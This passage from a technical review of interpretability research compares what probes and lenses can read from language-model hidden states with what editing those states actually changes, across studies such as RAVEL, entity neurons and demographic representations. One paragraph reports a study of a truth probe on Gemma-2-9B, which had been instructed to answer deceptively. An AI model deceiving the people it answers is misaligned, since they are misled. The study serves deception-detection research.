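| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive when compared with an edit that does nothing, which would have a disentanglement score of about 50 percent. Its cause score would be about zero, but its isolation score would be perfect because the benchmark keeps facts that the model answers correctly. The sparse autoencoder does no better, and replacing the whole state, the upper bound for an LRE edit, does worse. Huang and colleagues also report each method's score at the layer that did best on the test data, so the scores are slightly optimistic.

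Some attributes are much harder to separate than others. In one example, swapping the directions for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62 percent of the time. Multi-task DAS reduced these side effects, but it could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. These pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, which suggests that the model represents the attributes in each pair together.

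An edit can have side effects without being faulty. If the model now places Paris in Japan, it should also place Paris in Asia to be consistent. The isolation score counts that change as a failure because it requires every other attribute to stay the same. The score is most informative for attributes that do not imply one another, such as a musician's instrument and birthplace. To apply the same test to an LRE edit that changes Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, a researcher could ask for his birthplace after the edit and check that it hasn't become Cat Stevens's.

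Later results on RAVEL are uneven. The sparse autoencoder in *AdaptiveK* (2025) has a cause score of 0.6, roughly double that of others with similar sparsity, and an isolation score of 0.65. The two scores average about 0.63, so the edits are clearly better than doing nothing, but they still disturb other attributes about a third of the time. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) introduces a training method that makes an autoencoder less likely to split one concept across several features, but its RAVEL score is about the same as the baseline's. Features that look cleaner may therefore not give more specific edits.

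The choice of comparison attributes can also make the test easier to pass. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies multi-task DAS to the languages of cities in Llama-3.1-8B and checks that edits leave the continent and time zone unchanged. It does not check the country, which Huang and colleagues could not separate from language.

The choice between the gold object and the model's answer matters for edits too, and the model's answer is the more relevant target for testing faithfulness. DAS learns from labels that give the correct answer after each exchange. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) instead takes the target from the model's own probabilities for a list of possible answers. On MIB, a benchmark that includes RAVEL, this method performs about as well as training with labels. On science questions, it tracks the model's answers, including wrong ones,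 better than directions trained on the correct answers do.

### Neurons for individual entities

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) tested both sufficiency and necessity for individual neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. An MLP neuron responds to a pattern in the hidden state by adding a fixed vector to that state, scaled by the strength of the response. For each of 200 well-known entities, the researchers looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the entity's name, across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They call these neurons entity cells. In 99 percent of cases, the best candidate was in the first six layers.

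Multiplying a cell's activation by a negative number suppressed it. When the factor was −3, a score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 had this kind of selective effect.

Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 is a stronger intervention than removing the neuron, which would mean multiplying by zero. It adds the neuron's vector in the opposite direction at three times its usual strength, which could damage recall even if the model could manage without the neuron. The result shows that the vector can interfere with recall of facts about Obama in particular, but it is weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron to recall them.

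For the sufficiency test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They gave "X" an average entity representation and activated one cell. They tested this on 109 questions for which the model had a correct answer in its top five when given the real name. With the originally named entity's cell activated, a correct answer was in the top five for 63.3 percent of the questions. With another entity's cell, or with the average representation alone, the figure was 1.8 percent.

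The difference is large, but they chose the activation strength separately for each entity from nine settings between 1 and 200, which they acknowledge may make the result optimistic. A fair comparison would choose the strength for the wrong cells in the same way. The causal evidence was also weaker in the six other models they tested.

One neuron adds the same vector whether the question is about Obama's spouse or his birthplace. The most natural explanation is that the vector identifies Obama and later layers supply the requested fact. Like the country swap, the experiment supports a readout of the entity more directly than a readout of its attributes. Even the identification may be inexact, since the published list gives the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Japan and the Empire of Japan. All four entries passed the selectivity test,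 perhaps because the comparison entities were not closely related.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe how an edit can succeed by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose that part of the state has two components, $x$ and $y$. The first component, $x$, is 1 for trumpeters and −1 for guitarists, but it does not affect later layers. The second, $y$, does affect them, and a negative value favours "guitar", but $y$ is zero for every musician. The model therefore normally identifies the instrument through another pathway.

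A search for directions whose exchange changes the answer could settle on the diagonal $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Exchanging the component along $u$ between a trumpeter's state $s = (1, 0)$ and a guitarist's state $s' = (-1, 0)$ gives

$$s + u\,\bigl(u \cdot s' - u \cdot s\bigr) = (1, 0) + (-1, -1) = (0, -1)$$

Now $y$ is −1, a value it has for no real musician, and the answer becomes "guitar". Exchanging $x$ alone would not change the answer because later layers don't use it, and neither would exchanging $y$ alone, because both musicians have the same value. Exchanging along the diagonal changes the answer because it uses the information in $x$ to activate the unused component $y$. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in real models, including in factual recall.

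Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the definition of an illusion used by Makelov and colleagues also covers explanations most people would consider good. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. If they are right, showing that a direction splits into an ignored part and an unused part is not enough to reject an explanation. Checking whether the edited state resembles states the model produces naturally is still useful.

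An LRE edit partly avoids this problem. The low-rank inverse returns only directions that the LRE predicts will affect the output, so the edit would not use $x$. But nothing ensures that real subjects differ along those directions, so the edit could still use $y$. Hernandez and colleagues describe the edited Davis state as an approximation of the Cat Stevens state, and support this by showing that inserting either state succeeds at a similar rate. Measuring the distance between the two states would test this more directly.

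### Editing somewhere other than where the fact is stored

A successful edit does not show that the information was originally where the researcher made the change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this for edits to a model's weights in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing to estimate where the model handles a fact, and compared the results with how well they could replace that fact by editing each layer. The tracing results gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit, and edits could work well in layers that tracing did not identify as important.

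This weakens the argument that a readout at layer 10 must be faithful because editing layer 10 works. The edit may override information from elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the mismatch could arise because a weight edit activates a dormant pathway instead of changing the stored fact.

The main reply is that editing and tracing test different things. Tracing restores a state that the model normally computes, whereas a weight edit installs a new association strong enough to override the old one. Hase and colleagues found a relationship between tracing results and editing success for one variant of the editing task, but the choice of layer predicted success much better. A hidden-state edit that copies natural values is closer to tracing than a weight edit is. Even so, it should count as evidence about where the information is only if it works better at the proposed location than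 at comparable control locations.

### Later layers that compensate

Removal tests can also fail in the other direction, making a representation look unimportant when the model uses it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of individual attention layers during factual recall and found that later layers partly compensated. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading answer, and lower it less when an earlier layer has contributed less to it.

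Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the score of "trumpet" and a late MLP then subtracts 2. If a researcher removes the attention layer's contribution and the MLP stops subtracting, the final score falls by only 1. The change in the final score therefore understates the attention layer's direct contribution by a factor of three.

Researchers can account for compensation by later layers by measuring the direct contribution before those layers respond, or by holding their outputs at the values from the original run. Gurnee and colleagues do something similar when they hold the lens directions fixed while swapping the rest of a concept's representation. Their removal test covers a band of layers, which makes it harder for the model to restore the same directions immediately. Later layers can still compensate in other directions, so the facts that survive removal could still depend on the removed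 representations in an ordinary run.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

If researchers can search over enough possible edits, they may find one that works for almost any explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map from hidden states to the algorithm's variables can be. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, which could not do the task, and the interventions still produced the intended result 100 percent of the time. In such cases, the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the model.

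One response is to allow only simple maps. Muratore and Mathis restrict their method to linear maps for this reason. The restriction makes success more informative, but it assumes that the model represents the relevant information linearly. If it doesn't, a linear edit may fail even though the explanation is correct. It also helps to test the map on new entities, where it should do poorly if it has memorised its training examples.

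LRE edits are less vulnerable to this problem than directions trained to make edits succeed. LRE computes its matrix from the model's derivatives at eight examples, and researchers choose only a few settings to improve edit success. DAS has much more freedom because it learns its directions from the results of many interventions. A useful control for any method that searches for successful edits is to repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If the edits work just as well there, their success is weak evidence about what the trained model has learned.

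## Can an attribute be readable and yet not shape the answer?

GPT-J normally completes "The capital city of England is" with "London". If the false sentence "The capital city of England is Oslo" appears twice before this prompt, the model almost always answers "Oslo". A readout of its internal state at "England" will often still return "London". The readout then disagrees with the model's answer, although it may describe that state accurately.

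### Baiting the model with a falsehood

Hernandez and colleagues tested this with the attribute lens, which applies an LRE to a hidden state anywhere in a prompt and ranks the possible objects. They took facts that GPT-J gets right and added text meant to prompt a false answer. One kind of prompt states the falsehood twice before GPT-J completes it a third time. The other states it once, followed by the instruction "Repeat exactly". They applied the lens at the last mention of the subject. The table shows how often the true object ranked near the top, over 11,891 prompts of each kind.

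| | True object first (%) | In the top two (%) | In the top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, repeated falsehood | 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Attribute lens, repeated falsehood | 54 | 65 | 71 |
| Output, instruction to repeat | 3 | 17 | 25 |
| Attribute lens, instruction to repeat | 63 | 73 | 78 |

Given these figures, the lens's top-1 agreement with the output can be at most 48 percent for repeated falsehoods and 40 percent for instructions. Low agreement counts less against the readout here than it normally would, because the answer on these prompts probably comes from the false sentence, not from the subject state.

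*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) traces how GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, handles a conflict of this kind. A few late attention heads strongly promote the false word in the prompt. Two others help the true answer by attending mainly to the false word and lowering its score. Removing both cut the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines a competing explanation, that such heads suppress copying in general and so would also suppress a true statement in the prompt. Under either explanation, the outcome depends largely on whether the model copies a word from the prompt. If GPT-J works similarly, its answer can change from London to Oslo while its state for England stays much the same.

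The lens would then read the state accurately, but its readout would not reflect how GPT-J computed this answer, because GPT-J did not use "London" to produce "Oslo".

The lens could still be wrong. The last "England" comes after the false sentences, so attention may have added "Oslo" to its state. A researcher could check by copying that state into the same prompt without the bait. If GPT-J answered "Oslo", the state contained "Oslo" and the lens failed to detect it, perhaps because the LRE comes from ordinary prompts. If GPT-J answered "London", the lens would be right about the answer the state leads to, though later layers might have retrieved "London" rather than the state already containing it. Hernandez and colleagues do not report this test.

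It would also help to know what the lens returned in the 46 and 37 percent of cases where the true object was not first. "Oslo" would suggest that the bait had reached the state, while an unrelated city would suggest an ordinary decoding error, since LREs make many of those without any bait.

### Reading the wrong Thommessen

The entity lens confused the actor Rolf Thommessen with a law firm. Rohweder and colleagues call this reference competition, where several entities share part of a name and the readout describes the wrong one. This readout failed because it was supposed to describe the actor, whereas the lens did not fail on the baited prompts. The first name did not prevent the error, and Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the last few tokens of a name tend to dominate.

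The same problem appears with stars, whose names are often complicated. When OLMo writes freely about stars, it mentions the right constellation for 48 percent of them, but the constellation is in the lens's top five for only 6 percent. The model can therefore connect many stars with their constellations even when the lens does not show it.

Three checks should separate this failure from a disagreement caused by bait:

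| Check | Baited prompt about England | Reference competition for Rolf Thommessen |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question in a plain prompt | The answer agrees with the readout | The answer may still disagree with the readout |
| Read other attributes from the same state | They fit England | They fit the law firm |
| Change one part of the prompt | A different false city changes the answer but not the readout | A different first name hardly changes the readout, but adding "the actor" before the name may correct it |

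The first check is inconclusive if the model also confuses the actor with the firm. The lens may then be decoding the state correctly, with the error coming from the model. Alternatively, the state may contain information about both, with the firm's attributes ranking higher because the prompt "is known for" tends to bring up whichever is more famous. Inserting the state into a neutral prompt and having the model describe the subject could help locate the error. A description of an actor would suggest that the lens is at fault, while a description of a law firm would suggest that the error is in the state. Rohweder and colleagues recommend that future evaluations separate errors in identifying the subject from errors in decoding the relation, but they did not test a way to do this.

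### A partner's expertise

In the baited prompts, another source of information overrides the attribute. Several 2026 studies report attributes that are easy to read but have little effect when changed.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied whether a model represents how expert its conversation partner is. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning research. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. At every fourth of the model's 80 layers, they trained a linear probe to predict the partner's level from the internal state just before each new turn. Accuracy peaked at 79 percent at layer 8 and fell nearly to chance (25 percent) by layer 40.

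For the causal test, they used 48 pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise. They added the difference between the two states at a chosen layer, and measured how far it moved a second probe at the last layer:

$$E = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $p$ is the last probe's confidence in the source conversation's level. An effect of 1 means the whole difference reached the last layer, and 0 means none did. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where the first probe worked best, and 0.86 at layer 36.

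The result at layer 8 is a good reason not to choose where to edit by probe accuracy. The evidence that the model uses expertise from layer 36 onward is much weaker, because the effect is measured on a probe, and probes in the late layers could barely identify expertise in new conversations. With 8,192 dimensions and 56 examples, a probe can fit its training data without learning anything general. The late effect may therefore show only that a difference between two particular conversations persists to the last layer. A random vector of the same size did not have this effect, but a better control would be the difference between two conversations with the same level of expertise.

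Second, the effect on the output is unclear. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens. Yet Okamoto and Sarti report that the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs was only about $10^{-8}$, so no token's probability can have changed by more than about 0.01 percentage points. Both results can be right only if the tokens that changed places were almost equally likely.

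### Readable from the start of training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for a similar gap during training. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000. For four families of simple tasks, Xun trained a probe to read the correct answer from a hidden state. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onward.

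The models' own outputs took much longer to improve. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

Xun then pushed the state along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the answer with the effect of pushing it equally far in random directions. The effects did not differ significantly in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four of the other five effects went the wrong way, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only significant positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two significant results out of 48.

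Xun interprets this as readability coming before causal influence. But most of the models never showed a detectable influence, so the study is clearer evidence of a readable direction with no detected effect than of a delay. It also has limited power in the largest models. The largest effect in any model was 0.016, while the measurement noise was 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the 12-billion-parameter one. A replication on two OLMo-2 models found a weaker version of the same pattern.

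The probe's near-perfect accuracy at step 1,000 also suggests that the answer may be easy to extract from the wording of the tasks. Running the same probe on an untrained model would show how much of that accuracy depends on what the model has learned.

### Demographic groups

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) compared Mistral-7B's representations of 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, with survey data from the Pew Research Center. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how much their survey answers differed and how far apart the model's internal states for them were. The two sets of distances had a rank correlation of up to 0.63, after a correction for picking the best of 1,089 places in the network. This comparison needs no trained probe. Robbani calls a high correlation "faithful". In this third sense of the word, the model's internal arrangement of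 groups matches the real world, whether or not the model uses it.

When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, Mistral's survey predictions moved toward the new group's real answers by only about 0.004 on average, compared with a prediction error of about 0.37. The group therefore had little effect on the predictions by any route. By contrast, changing a musician's name in the prompt clearly changes the answer about which instrument they play. It is useful to change the prompt before editing the model's internal state, because this shows how large an effect an edit could reasonably have.

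Robbani also replaced the outputs of all 32 attention heads in layer 11 at the identity token. The clearest effect was for groups defined by race and political ideology ($p = 0.002$), even though their correlation with the survey was among the lowest, at 0.30. For age and party, which had the highest correlation (0.63), the effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Six types of group are too few to establish that the correlation and the causal effect are unrelated, but a high correlation did not guarantee a significant effect.

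One head in layer 11 matched the survey distances for all six types. Robbani patched that head alone for three of the types, and the patch never moved the predictions significantly in the right direction. For race and religion, it moved them the wrong way in all 12 pairs of groups tested. A probe trained on the same head was 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey results than the model's own answers were, but it could barely rank the groups on any single question. A baseline that ignored the group did better than any of the readouts.

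### Do these results apply to training-free readouts?

Most of this evidence comes from trained probes. Training rewards a probe for separating the labels, so it can learn a direction that later layers do not use. It can also combine directions that affect the answer with others that do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. Removing the probe's whole direction from the state changed 18 percent of the model's answers, so the direction does affect them.

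They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the state into features. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed about 6 percent of answers. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both for the probe and for the model's sensitivity to them changed 12 percent, even though this removed less than half as much of the state. The features that contribute most to a readout are therefore not necessarily the ones that contribute most to the answer.

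An LRE is less prone to this problem because its matrix consists of derivatives of the output. If the LRE responds strongly to a direction, a small change along that direction moved the model's output state, at least on average over the eight examples. This inference holds only for states and prompts like those examples, not for a baited prompt, where the model can copy the answer from elsewhere.

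An attribute that the logit lens reads from a subject state may not affect the answer. For example, "Trumpet" could rank highly at "Davis" even if no attention head carries that information to the final position, where the model gives its answer.

The Jacobian lens is in between, because it favours directions that affect the output on some prompts, though perhaps not on the one being studied. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues tested Spanish passages, the model still continued in Spanish after they replaced the "Spanish" that the lens read with "French".

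### Influence without a readable answer

Conversely, a representation can affect the answer even though a readout of it performs badly. Hernandez and colleagues report several such relations in GPT-J. When the attribute is the tool used for a task, the LRE matches the model's answer only 29 percent of the time, but edits based on the same LRE succeed 76 percent of the time. When it is a company's chief executive, the figures are 6 and 31 percent. Editing is the easier test, but given these gaps, a low match rate is still weak evidence that the model does not use what the LRE reads.

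Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in an image network trained to count simple shapes. In the middle layers, they copied the state of one shape from an image with two shapes into an image with only that shape. The model's count changed from one to two, although a trained probe recovered the count poorly from such states. In the final layers, the probe was over 90 percent accurate, but copying the states no longer changed the count. The middle-layer states seem to carry only rough information, since in tests with more shapes, copying them often moved the count in the right direction without reaching the correct total.

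In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared the logit lens with function vectors on 12 tasks, including capitals and past tenses, in six language models. A function vector is the average difference between a model's states on prompts with worked examples of a task and on prompts without them. Steering adds this vector to the state at the end of a new prompt, which can make the model perform the task. Nadaf counted steering as working if accuracy exceeded 10 percent, and the lens as working if, at its best layer, the answer was in the top ten for more than 10 percent of examples. Steering worked without the lens in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and the lens worked without steering in three.

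Part of this gap comes from how the two methods were compared. The lens read the model before steering, at layers up to the last, where the logit lens is the same as the model's output. If it failed at every layer, the unsteered model would not have given the answer as its next token. Steering was also scored more leniently, since for most tasks the answer could appear anywhere in the first few generated tokens.

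Nadaf's reading of the steered model is more informative. On the tasks where only steering worked, adding the vector hardly changed what the logit lens read from the intermediate layers of Llama and Gemma, even though the models now answered correctly. The function vectors themselves did not point to sensible answer words either, even when their steering accuracy was over 90 percent. This is not very surprising, because a single vector for capitals has to work for every country, so it cannot contain a specific answer such as "Paris" or "Tokyo". It probably represents the task and is therefore closer to the relation than to the object. When Nadaf trained a small neural network to read the answers in the 10 cases, it succeeded in five, so in those five the information was present in a form that the logit lens could not read.

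### Comparing agreement with causal effect

The table gives one case for each combination of agreement and causal effect. In all four cases, the researchers changed the direction or component that the readout used. The baited prompts belong in the bottom row, but their column is unknown because Hernandez and colleagues do not report editing the subject state on those prompts.

| | Changing what the readout uses changes the answer | No effect in the intended direction found |
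|---|---|---|
| **Readout matches the output** | Countries' capitals in GPT-J: the LRE matches 88 percent of answers, and 99 percent of edits succeed | Simple tasks in Pythia-12B at the end of training: the probe and the output both identify the correct answer well (AUROC 0.99 and 0.91), but steering along the probe's direction has no detectable effect |
| **Readout does not match the output** | Tools for tasks in GPT-J: the LRE matches 29 percent of answers, but 76 percent of edits succeed | Age and party in Mistral-7B: a probe on one attention head is closer to the survey data than the model's answers are, but patching that head does not move the answers toward the data |
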